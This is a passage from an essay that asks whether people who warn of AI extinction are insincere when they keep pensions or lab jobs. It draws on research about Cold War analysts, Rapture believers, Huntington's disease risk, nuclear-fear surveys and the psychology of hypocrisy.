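The ethicists' conduct matched their stated views more closely than the other two groups' did on voting, but less closely on charity. Voting takes about an hour, while a donation can be as large as the giver is willing to make it, so this fits the pattern of the pharmacists and the climate researchers who fly.

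Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than as good as their principles require. This might explain some of the differences among doomers. A researcher whose colleagues all have pensions will probably have one too. At the workplace described at the London party in 2022, where reportedly nobody took more than the minimum pension, a new employee would probably have done the same. In both places, an employee's pension would be as much evidence of what their colleagues do as of their own p(doom).

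### Daniel Ellsberg's pension

Critics may object that flying, X-rays and steak are poor comparisons for a belief that everyone will soon be dead. Cold War nuclear strategists are a better comparison, and two of them acted as critics say doomers should.

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, in 1971. In the late 1950s he was an analyst at RAND, a think tank close to the Pentagon, working on how to prevent a Soviet nuclear attack. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he writes that he and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, didn't join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. They were in their late twenties, and neither thought he had a chance of collecting on it. Bunk's profile *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* retells the story from the book.

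The two men must have thought that war was very likely. A 28-year-old who planned to retire at 65 had 37 years to go. If the chance of nuclear war was 5% a year, he had a 15% chance of reaching retirement without one. At 10% a year, Christiano's figure for an AI takeover in the next year, he had a 2% chance. So if Ellsberg meant literally that they had no chance, he was assuming a risk of about 10% a year or more, and at that level of risk his decision fits the saving model.

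The story has limits as evidence. Ellsberg published it nearly sixty years after the event, and many people in their twenties neglect their pensions even though they don't expect a war. He also names only two people, so it's unclear whether their older colleagues, who read the same secret reports, joined the plan.

Ellsberg says the analysts at RAND believed they were working to save the world. In his first summer he worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and his colleagues talked only about work at lunch. But their social lives went on normally, and the analysts and their wives often gave dinner parties. Their fear affected their work much more than their social lives, which is how Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz think a worried person should live. Some people who work on AI risk recognize their own field in Ellsberg's description, including what he says about pensions.

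Ellsberg's fear was sincere, but he was wrong about the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts believed that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles (the "missile gap") and might soon be able to destroy America's forces in a surprise attack. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, Ellsberg recalls that in August 1961 the head of the US Strategic Air Command estimated that the Soviets had a thousand such missiles. A month later Ellsberg learned that they had four, while the United States had forty. He blames Air Force intelligence, since a strong enemy helped to justify the Air Force's budget. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites the episode to warn against rushing to build new weapons on poor intelligence.

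The danger of nuclear war was real, as the Cuban missile crisis showed a year later. But the war didn't come, and Ellsberg lived to be 92. His decision to give up the pension is decent evidence that he believed what he said, but not that he was right, and the same is true of Soares's decision about his retirement account.

Ellsberg's pension also mattered less than his work. While he was declining to save for old age, he was helping to plan for nuclear war. He argued for aiming a first strike at military targets rather than cities, hoping this might make a war survivable. He later concluded that he and his colleagues had helped to make the real danger worse. A critic in 1959 who asked only about his pension would have found him consistent and missed the work that could have affected everyone else.

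Ellsberg was still pessimistic in 2018, at 87, when he told Wiblin that humanity was "very unlikely" to survive the combination of nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and other dangers. His forecast was bleaker than most doomers' forecasts, though he attached no date to it. Meanwhile, he was preparing a paperback edition of his book and having his files digitized, which seems odd if nobody will be around to read them. He explained that he acts "as if we have a chance". Few people would doubt his sincerity, since he had risked life in prison to leak the Pentagon Papers.

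### Which doomers do these comparisons help?

Climate scientists who fly are a good comparison for doomers who use AI. A return flight across the Atlantic emits very roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. A climate scientist who skips the flight therefore makes almost no difference to the climate, much as a doomer who cancels a chatbot subscription makes almost no difference to the risk from AI.

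The comparison with climate scientists who fly works badly for the people who run frontier labs, because their decisions may affect the outcome. Flying is also a side effect of a climate scientist's work, whereas a lab exists to build AI. A closer parallel would be the chief executive of an oil company who says that oil may destroy civilization and keeps drilling. He might believe this, but he couldn't excuse himself by saying that one person makes no difference. An ordinary engineer at a lab is more like a geologist at the oil company, who has less influence than the chief executive but has still chosen to work there.

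The Manhattan Project is a better comparison than either for people who build something dangerous because they fear that someone worse will build it first. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg's memoir, Rotblat was the only scientist who did.

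The others weren't necessarily lying when they said they feared a German bomb. Rotblat later recalled that some had stayed out of scientific curiosity, and others because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. So people can join a project for a sincere reason and stay after that reason has gone. The AI companies' reason that "our rivals would build it anyway" could disappear too. If rivals agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had, a company that had given only this reason should also stop. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI, so he could consistently go on building, but he would lose his excuse for hurrying. The rivals haven't stopped, so nobody yet knows what the companies would do.

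Doctors who smoke are an imperfect comparison for doomers. Weakness of will can explain why a doctor takes a pleasure now and risks harm later, but it can't explain why Bloom's professor would go on saving for retirement if he were 99% sure of extinction, since temptation would push him to spend the money. Inertia is a better explanation, because pension contributions usually come out of a salary automatically.

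Doomers who never get round to changing their investments are more like patients who don't take their statins. Both fail to act, and people put off dull tasks even when their lives depend on them. But statins clearly help people with heart disease, while it isn't clear that put options are a good buy for someone with a 10% p(doom).

The critics' best reply is that extinction within a few years would be much sooner and much worse than the harms in most of these studies. Most of the damage from a flight falls on other people, much of it decades later, and is easy to ignore, whereas doomers expect to die themselves. A doctor with untreated diabetes also risks his own life, but usually over a longer period. Only the RAND analysts expected a catastrophe that was both near and enormous, and the two whose choices we know about changed their finances.

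That supports the critics when they question someone nearly certain of doom. It doesn't help them much against Hubinger, whose forecast works out at about 1% a year, perhaps a tenth of the danger Ellsberg seems to have assumed. The size of the catastrophe is mainly a reason for doomers to change what they work on rather than how they save for retirement.

Even where a comparison fits, it only helps against the charge of insincerity. If sincere experts often fail to live by their own views, a doomer who fails to may well be sincere too. But a fault isn't excused by being common, so a researcher who thinks it is wrong to build superintelligence and helps to build it anyway can't defend himself by pointing to ethics professors who eat meat despite thinking it wrong.

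## Can people sincerely believe in doom and not act on it?

The studies of climate scientists, doctors and ethicists recorded what those experts do, but assumed that they believe their own warnings. In May 2011, four economists measured belief by offering money to people who said the world would end within days.

### A paid test with a deadline

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer five months of earthquakes and chaos until God destroyed the world in October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date. News reports described followers who spent down their savings or closed their businesses.

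If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to test his followers' belief. On two Sundays that month, they set up a table outside his Bible study and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. They made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgement Day, but their church refuses to set a date for it. The results cover 23 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists.

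Each person saw a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed one or more coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. If the person had circled the amount on that ball, they got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise they got a $5 cheque dated that day.

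Under these rules people do best by answering honestly, because their answers decide only whether they get the later amount or the $5, not which ball is drawn. Someone who would happily wait for $20 but circled only amounts above $100, hoping to get more, would get just $5 if the $50 ball were drawn.

All but one of Camping's 23 followers refused to wait for any amount up to $500, and the exception would wait only for $200 or more. The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7, showing about as much impatience as ordinary people do in laboratory studies.

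The Adventists' answers show how much of a refusal could be mere impatience. Suppose a person values a payment in four weeks at a fraction d of its face value, and thinks the world has a chance p of carrying on as usual. An offer of v dollars is then exactly as good as $5 today when

5 = d × p × v

For the median Adventist, d is 5/7. If v is $500, then p is 1.4%, so a follower who turned down $500 must have been at least 98.6% sure that the Rapture was coming.

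Making refusal more expensive had no visible effect. A person willing to wait for any amount above $5 would have received $79 on average if the choice counted. For some people, the choice had a 50% chance of counting, so refusing cost them about $37 on average. For others, the chance was only 6%, and refusing cost less than $5 on average. Camping's followers refused almost unanimously in both groups.

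Private choices with money at stake are better evidence of belief than most public conduct. A believer who gives up a business may do it partly to win the respect of other believers. Other people also knew what Kokotajlo and Soares gave up. In the experiment, people chose privately. The researchers controlled the payments, so they didn't have to rely on participants' accounts of their sacrifices.

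The sample was small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some objected that the experiment looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. They were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to have exaggerated the result. More seriously, a follower who thought God was watching wasn't really choosing in private. Accepting a cheque dated June might have felt like a lapse of faith, so a refusal could show loyalty as well as expectation. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the claim in the blog post on God and the Singularity that nobody truly believes such things.

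### What a doomer would choose

This shows that sincere belief in doom affects the choices of people who are nearly certain and have a date, but the same test would barely detect a typical doomer's belief. Someone as patient as the median Adventist who saw a chance q that everyone would be dead within four weeks would want 7/(1 − q) dollars to wait, which is only slightly more than $7 when q is small.

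| Belief about extinction | Smallest payment in four weeks that beats $5 now |
|---|---|
| No danger | $7.00 |
| 10% within ten years | $7.01 |
| 20% within ten years | $7.01 |
| 50% within ten years | $7.04 |
| 99% within ten years | $7.25 |
| 10% within the four weeks | $7.78 |
| 20% within the four weeks | $8.75 |
| 98.6% within the four weeks | $500 |

Even Bloom's professor, who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 99%, would ask for only 25 cents more than someone who saw no danger. The Adventists are a real example. On average they gave Judgement Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, yet most chose like people who weren't expecting it. Spread over 35 years, a 40% chance is only about 0.1% in any four weeks.

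Researchers could instead offer doomers a choice between $100 now and a larger payment in ten years. Someone who put the chance of extinction over that period at 10% should want a later payment 11% larger than an otherwise similar person who saw no danger. At 20% they should want 25% more, at 50% twice as much, and at 99% a hundred times as much. But ordinary people differ a great deal in patience. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year would want $122, while someone who discounts it by 10% would want $259. The test could therefore expose someone who only pretended to be 99% sure, but it couldn't show whether someone sincerely believed the chance was 10% or was just mildly impatient. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky offered a similar choice between money now and money later, but in public and with only one doomer.

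### Living with a real risk of early death

Most doomers are uncertain, so people who face a large but uncertain risk of dying early are a better comparison than Camping's followers. A person whose parent has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene. Carriers usually fall ill between 30 and 50, and there is no cure. People can find out for certain whether they carry the gene by taking a blood test that costs a few hundred dollars.

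*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) uses data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, whom doctors followed for up to ten years. None had taken the test when they joined, and only about 7% took it during the study.

People who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't, and much more likely to report major changes in their finances. They were also more likely to marry and to have a pregnancy, perhaps because they did these things sooner than they otherwise would have.

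In almost every comparison, people who were unsure behaved like those who were sure they were safe, rather than somewhere in between. Many of them recognized that they were in serious danger, since even those with few symptoms put their own risk at about 40% on average. If a 40% chance of a fatal illness in middle age makes no visible difference to when people marry or retire, critics shouldn't expect much visible effect from a 10% chance of extinction.

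The comparison has limits. Few people in the study were sure they had the gene, so the estimates for them are rough. The questionnaire asked about big events such as marriage and retirement, so it would have missed smaller changes such as saving slightly less or taking better holidays. People can also sensibly put off a big decision while they wait to see whether symptoms appear.

Oster and her co-authors think the main explanation is hope. Among people whose symptoms made the examining doctors at least 99% sure they had the disease, people put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% said there was no chance at all. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future, so optimism makes them happier now but leads them to make worse plans.

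In the model, being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, being ill with the right plans is worth 0, and planning for the wrong outcome costs L. Anticipation counts for δ times as much as the outcome itself. A person then does best to believe they are healthy, and to plan accordingly, until the true risk reaches

1/2 + δ(1 + L) / (4L)

If anticipation has no weight, people switch plans when the risk passes 50%. If δ and L are both 0.5, they don't switch until it reaches 87.5%. People don't have to choose a belief deliberately, because ignoring the symptoms has the same effect.

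This model fits people who avoid thinking about AI better than it fits most doomers. The people at risk of Huntington's lowered their estimates towards what they hoped, whereas doomers state high estimates in public. Jeff Kaufman, who plans for AI at work and has basically been ignoring it outside work, may fall between the two groups.

Certain bad news clearly changes plans. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) estimates that a 1% cut in life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 1%. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade shortened a 20-year-old student's life expectancy by about five years. If the same relationship holds, six to nine of every hundred such students who would otherwise have gone to college would skip it. The other ninety or so would still go, and to a critic they would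 look as if they didn't believe their own forecast.

### The fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer parallel than an inherited disease, because it threatens everyone at once. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 that share had fallen to 29%.

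Most Americans also thought that any major war would be nuclear, and about 70% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor (Fiske 1986). Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. In one of them, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average. Spread over forty years, that is about 10% a decade, the same as Hubinger's figure for AI. Fiske summarized what Americans did about the danger as "Most people do nothing." They didn't write to Congress, join campaigns or sign petitions.

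That describes politics, but the fear may have affected their finances. Russett and Slemrod analysed telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, as the saving model predicts. The link remained after they allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Gloomy people might still save less for reasons the survey missed, but the result suggests that a belief can affect how much a person saves without an observer noticing.

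Comparisons between countries give a larger and less believable result. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s. For each additional 10% of the population that thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. That difference seems too large for fear alone to explain, because even if those people had all gone from saving 15% of their income to saving nothing, the national rate would have fallen by only about 1.5 points. Countries also differ in many other ways, and nineteen is a small sample.

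Slemrod's earlier study of the United States over time, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, also found a large effect. It measured the threat by the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists think catastrophe is. Slemrod didn't consider his tests conclusive.

### What the public says about AI

Americans now say similar things about AI, and most do as little about it. In the October 2025 survey, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, with a margin of error of about three points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). In the same survey, 60% thought AI likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer, according to Android Central, so at least 13% thought both likely. SmarterArticles adds that 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

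These answers don't contradict each other. A chatbot can be useful today even if its successors turn out to be deadly, just as petrol is useful to a driver who fears climate change.

The warnings of September 2026 made little difference to what most people did. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults taken the following week, 17% said it was almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. About half thought the AI leaders behind the warnings really believed them. SmarterArticles argues that a conviction this widespread would normally produce huge petitions, boycotts and a bloc of voters. Instead, it says, the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people.

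The contrast is striking but not quite fair, because the protest was in London, more than six months before the September warnings, while the poll was of Americans. SmarterArticles also points out that AI wasn't among the sixteen national worries in a Gallup survey in March, but the list was fixed, so the omission shows what Gallup chose to ask about. POLITICO's poll gives a better sign that the public wants something done, since 48% said AI development should pause and 31% wanted it to carry on.

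Many of the poll answers are probably not settled opinions. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 41% said yes. That question covers AI and every other technology, so one might expect more people to say yes to it than to a question about AI alone, but fewer did.

### Beliefs that people state but don't use

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation for answers like these in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do without their having to think about it, from reflective beliefs, which people can state and defend without drawing many practical conclusions. One of his examples is Pizzagate, a 2016 rumour that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Many people said they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children,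 but other believers did no more than give the restaurant a one-star review, which is much less than people would normally do if they thought children were being abused there.

Mercier's account probably fits many of the people who told YouGov that AI would destroy humanity, since most of them have never had to make a decision that depended on that belief. It doesn't fit Hubinger or Kokotajlo, who have built careers around the danger and reason about it every day. Bloom's professor could be a mixed case, because he had worked out how an AI might bribe people into making a virus but perhaps hadn't considered how that danger should affect decisions about his pension.

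The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a similar distinction in *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014). A factual belief, such as that the shop shuts at six, guides a person in every setting and changes when the evidence does. A religious credence mostly guides people in religious settings, helps show which group they belong to, and is much less sensitive to evidence. Van Leeuwen cites a study of villagers in Madagascar, who were more likely to say that a dead man's mind lived on if they had just heard a story about his tomb than if they had heard one about his death in hospital.

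Critics who call AI doom a religion may have something like this in mind. A doomer who talked about extinction at conferences but never thought of it when taking out a mortgage or choosing a job would fit the description. Soares doesn't fit it, because his belief affects both his work and his savings. Many doomers also change their forecasts when AI progresses faster or slower than they expected, which a credence of this kind wouldn't lead them to do.

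Camping's followers are a difficult case for Van Leeuwen. Their belief guided a private choice about money, as a factual belief would, but they kept it despite very strong evidence against it. Augenblick and his co-authors read 1,538 messages from the followers' online forum. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had ignored daylight saving time. Members went on proposing new times until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgement had taken place. People can therefore act fully in line with a belief while paying hardly any attention to whether it is true.

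Calmness needs a different explanation, and another philosopher, Tamar Szabó Gendler, offers one in *Alief and Belief* (2008). Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon know it will hold them, but many still tremble when they step onto it. Gendler calls this automatic response an "alief". An alief can contradict what a person believes because it depends on what they see and are used to.

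A doomer would have the opposite conflict, believing there is danger while seeing only ordinary things, such as a quiet office, children doing homework and an AI correcting a spreadsheet. Someone in those surroundings could feel calm and still sincerely predict disaster, much as the visitor on the walkway can tremble and still sincerely believe the glass is strong. This is a good answer to Wennerberg and Bernstein, who found the doomers' tone suspicious. It is a weaker explanation of why a doomer would pay into a pension or choose a particular employer, because people normally have time to think about those decisions.

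Eric Schwitzgebel, who surveyed the ethics professors, thinks that whether someone believes something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he treats a belief as a bundle of tendencies to say, feel, infer and do certain things. He gives the example of a man who learns that a bridge on his way to work has closed. If asked, the man would say it was closed, yet every morning he absent-mindedly drives towards it. Schwitzgebel says it isn't quite right to say either that he believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't, because he has only some of the tendencies that make up the belief.

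Bloom's professor would be in the same position as the driver if he would have told a court that the chance of extinction was 99%, but still kept paying into a pension and expected to see his children graduate. It would then be more useful to ask which of his decisions the belief affected than whether he really believed it.

Schwitzgebel's approach also explains why the charge doesn't fit moderate doomers. A person who puts extinction at 10% believes that it probably won't happen. That person would share most of everyone else's tendencies, such as making plans for next year and being astonished if the world suddenly ended. The differences might include worrying now and then, supporting safety rules, and perhaps changing jobs. Hubinger has never claimed to be sure that he will die soon, so critics are wrong to expect him to act as if he were.

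### When there is nothing useful to do

Many people may believe in the danger in the ordinary way but not act because they can't think of anything worth doing about it. This explanation is simpler than those of Mercier, Van Leeuwen, Gendler and Schwitzgebel, who all look for something unusual in a person's state of mind.

In her review, Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views about nuclear war than other Americans did. The two groups differed more in how often they thought about it and whether they expected action to work.

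| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Could I survive it? | What they typically did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | yes | no | wrote to Congress, gave money to campaigns |
| Survivalists | no | yes | built shelters, stored food and water |
| Most people | no | no | nothing |

Each group did what made sense given its answers. Fiske concludes that staying fairly calm and inactive isn't irrational if one is right to think that acting would change nothing. She compares the public to a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, believes she can't change those odds, and goes on with her normal life. Some people call the friend brave, while others say she is in denial.

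The evidence isn't conclusive, because campaigning may have led activists to believe that it works. Attention seems to matter too. Activists thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day, but that was far more than most people did. In November 1983 a television film about a nuclear attack, *The Day After*, made the whole country think about the subject for a few weeks. It didn't change what people thought the government should do, or prompt a flood of letters to the White House or Congress. But with the danger in mind and an easy first step available, a few viewers called an antinuclear phone number given on television or contacted campaign groups, mostly to ask for information.

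Social norms probably explain much of the remaining gap between belief and action. Someone who expects a normal future can study, find a job and join the company pension, and everyone around them will understand the plan. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% would have to invent their own plan, explain it to their family, and accept that some people would think they had lost their mind.

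Camping's followers needed neither courage nor anyone's permission to take the economists' $5, and if they were right about the Rapture, it was obviously the better deal. That makes the experiment a much fairer test of belief than asking why someone hasn't left a career or joined a hunger strike.

Helplessness is a better excuse for some people than for others. A nurse in Ohio who read Coxon's thread could believe all of it and reasonably conclude that she could do little about it. Amodei and Altman can't use that excuse, since few people have more influence over how companies build AI.

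## Does a warner's inconsistency count against the warning?

If a doomer's conduct fits badly with the forecast, a listener who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to infer from the conduct how sincere the doomer is, and from the sincerity how real the danger is. Both inferences can be wrong. Harold Camping's followers passed a strict test of sincerity, but the world did not end. A salesman who exaggerates the risk of burglary to sell alarms may still have customers who get burgled.

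### When a speaker's conduct matters

Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the fallacy of dismissing a claim because the person making it doesn't live by it. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, gives the example of a man who never exercises but urges someone else to. Medical evidence settles whether exercise is healthy, and his own habits aren't part of it. Likewise, if an engineer warns about AI but still saves for a pension, the pension isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

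But people often accept a claim without checking it because they trust the speaker. Aikin (2008) points out in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* that there is no reason to defer to an authority who doesn't believe their own advice. If conduct is evidence of what an authority believes, it is relevant to whether anyone should defer to them. Most people rely on trust when they evaluate claims about AI. For example, a reader of Hubinger's post who has never trained a model mostly has to take his word for it.

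Aikin also sets conditions that a charge of hypocrisy must meet. The speaker must be in circumstances similar to those the advice covers. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 can stay up late without hypocrisy, because adults need less sleep. The conduct must also be a habit. A vegetarian who gives in once and eats ribs is weak-willed, not insincere. Finally, the conduct must be recent, since an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. By this last standard, the help Yudkowsky gave DeepMind around 2010 is poor evidence of what he believes now.

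Musk founded xAI too soon after calling for a pause to have that excuse, but he could answer that he wanted everyone to pause, not just himself. Aikin illustrates this defence with a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they can overpower him, but one who rushes him alone will get shot. A passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber isn't a hypocrite for staying in his seat. The analogy works well for an engineer who supports a treaty and keeps an ordinary job at a lab. It works less well for Musk, since a passenger who stays in his seat isn't adding to the danger.

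Inconsistency can even support part of what a speaker says, which Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". A father who can't stop smoking is good evidence that cigarettes are addictive. Similarly, Anthropic says that competition makes it very hard for one company to slow down alone, and its decision to drop its promise to pause is some evidence for this claim, though a company that simply wanted to keep selling would do the same. The decision is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

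### How far should confidence in the warner fall?

Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a warner is sincere, and that 60% of sincere warners would carry on living as before, as would 90% of insincere ones. These figures are invented for illustration. Out of 100 such warners, 80 are sincere, and 48 of those carry on. Of the 20 insincere ones, 18 carry on. So 48 of the 66 who carry on are sincere, and learning that a warner's life is unchanged should lower the listener's confidence from 80% to 73%.

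The listener's confidence should therefore fall only from 80% to 73%. Someone who starts at 50% should fall to 40% on the same evidence.

When a warner doesn't do something the warning calls for, how much we should doubt their sincerity depends on how much more likely an insincere person is than a sincere one not to do it. That difference is largest when the act requires little sacrifice and the warner claims to be nearly certain.

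| What the warner claims to believe | What the warner doesn't do | Chance of this if sincere | Chance of this if insincere | Listener's confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | resign from a well-paid job | 95% | 99% | 79% |
| 50% chance within ten years | save noticeably less | 60% | 90% | 73% |
| 99% chance within ten years | stop saving for old age | 30% | 90% | 57% |
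| near-certainty within days | take $5 now over $500 in a month | 5% | 95% | 17% |

These figures are also invented, though the 5% in the last row is close to the 4% of Camping's followers who would wait for the money. A follower who was happy to wait was probably only pretending to believe.

A doomer who keeps a job, a pension, a mortgage and an ordinary portfolio usually keeps all four for the same reasons, such as habit, family or a moderate forecast. Once the listener knows about the pension, the mortgage therefore adds very little evidence. If the four were separate pieces of evidence, each as informative as the 60% and 90% in the first example, together they would lower confidence from 80% to 44%. Because they overlap, the drop should be smaller.

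### From the warner's sincerity to the chance of extinction

The listener's estimate of the danger should move much less than their confidence that the warner is sincere. Suppose they would put the chance of extinction at 10% if they were sure the warner was sincere, and at 5% if they were sure the warner was not. If their confidence falls from 80% to 73%, their estimate falls from 9.0% to 8.6%. Proof that the warner was lying would lower it only to 5%, because this listener has other reasons to worry, such as the opinions of other experts.

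The warner's sincerity matters even less to someone who can follow the arguments. Such a reader can look for mistakes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and any mistakes would be the same whether or not its authors were saving for retirement. Aikin reasonably objects that a bad argument can look good to someone who doesn't know the subject, so signs that its author is insincere are a reason to suspect that the author picked the evidence selectively. That reason is good if the listener has heard only one side, but weaker in a long public dispute, where critics such as Gary Marcus have a strong reason to point out what the doomers left out.

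Sincerity matters most when a warner knows something the public doesn't. Staff at frontier labs work with models before anyone outside can use them, and they know which safety methods have failed. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, outsiders can't easily check, so they have to consider whether he would say so if it were false. It was an awkward thing to say shortly before a share offering, and that is better evidence of his honesty than anything about his pension. Yudkowsky and Soares don't work at a lab and rely mostly on arguments that readers can judge for themselves, so their private lives matter less to their case.

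### How audiences react to inconsistency

Researchers have tested how audiences respond to inconsistent experts, mostly with climate scientists. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The surveys randomly varied the description of the speaker's carbon footprint. Speakers who used little energy at home averaged 0.55 for credibility on a scale from −1 to +1, and those who used a lot averaged 0.00.

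The same team repeated the test with 3,646 people (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*). This time the speaker also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When someone in his audience asked about his own energy use, he described either a modest home with a low bill or a large one with a high bill. His credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. But support for most of the policies was only about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he described the large home, and for renewable energy the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

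So participants thought much less of the researcher and only slightly less of his policy, roughly as the arithmetic above suggests they should. Trust in his expertise may have fallen much less than his credibility score, because two of the six statements in the score are about whether his behaviour matches his advice and whether he has good reasons for that behaviour. If the only change was that people went from agreeing with those two statements to disagreeing, his score would drop by 0.33, three-quarters of the difference.

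The speakers were imaginary, and the participants were more liberal than the average American. The speaker with the large house was also ignoring his own advice to the audience. A doomer with a pension hasn't told others to give up theirs, so the experiment is a better guide to how people might react to a founder who tells rivals to slow down while rushing ahead himself.

Participants didn't always judge researchers most harshly for the most harmful conduct. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that high energy use at home hurt a researcher's credibility more than flying did, although flying made up much more of the researcher's footprint. Attari and her colleagues suggest that people may excuse flights as part of the job. Anyone who judged doomers the same way would give too much weight to their pensions and not enough to their work.

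*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies. Paul Bloom, the psychologist who asked the professor about his pension, is a co-author. In the first study, 619 people read stories about doping, cheating in an exam, missing a deadline and infidelity. They thought better of a character who condemned the offence, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an offence improved a character's reputation more than plainly denying having committed it.

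The later studies looked at characters who did what they condemned. Participants thought slightly worse of someone who condemned illegally downloading music and then did it than of someone who falsely denied doing it. But they forgave characters who condemned an offence and admitted that they sometimes committed it, rating them no worse than people who committed it and said nothing. Admitting to an unrelated offence didn't help. Jordan calls this forgiveness "striking" in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. The researchers conclude that people resent hypocrites for their false claim to virtue.

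If that is right, openness should protect doomers somewhat. Hubinger has never hidden that he works at Anthropic, so nobody could mistake him for someone who refuses any part in building AI. Bloom's professor might have made a better impression by answering, even if he had to admit that he had a pension and hadn't thought about it.

Being open about a complicated position can lose a person approval, though. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 people, finds that those who say lying is sometimes acceptable, and lie on that basis, can lose more approval than hypocrites who condemn all lying. Amodei may have a similar problem. "Nobody should build this" is a simpler moral position than "careful people should build this before careless ones do", and an audience may prefer the simpler one even from someone who doesn't follow it.

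People also look harder for hypocrisy when they dislike the message. In *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, Pillow, Hale and colleagues (2023) found that 237 participants saw more hypocrisy in people who had threatened their self-esteem, freedom to choose or sense of belonging, and were then more likely to reject those people's advice. The study can't show which came first, since discovering someone's hypocrisy may itself feel threatening. Still, the finding may apply to warnings about AI, because few messages are less welcome than a forecast that everyone may die.

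People who take a danger seriously can also make charges of hypocrisy. Gunster, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?*, collected 892 items about climate hypocrisy from twelve newspapers in four countries. More of them supported action on climate change (396) than opposed it (315). Opponents typically criticized campaigners for their houses and flights to discredit the cause, while supporters criticized governments for breaking their promises. Soares and Hendrycks used the charge as the supporters did when they signed the statement against Anthropic, demanding that the company live up to its warnings.

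### Losing the right to blame

A hypocrite may also lose the moral right to criticize others, which philosophers call the standing to blame. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school entrance exam, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for it. She replies, "Who are you to blame me?" Jeff is right that Kate cheated, and she isn't denying it. He may have lost his standing to blame her, but he hasn't lost his credibility.

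Fritz and Miller describe hypocrites as people who are ready to blame others for a fault but not themselves, without a good reason for the difference. They argue that everyone's right to blame others rests on the moral equality of persons, and that hypocrites forfeit this right because they reject that equality by making an exception of themselves. Jeff would keep this right if he also blamed himself.

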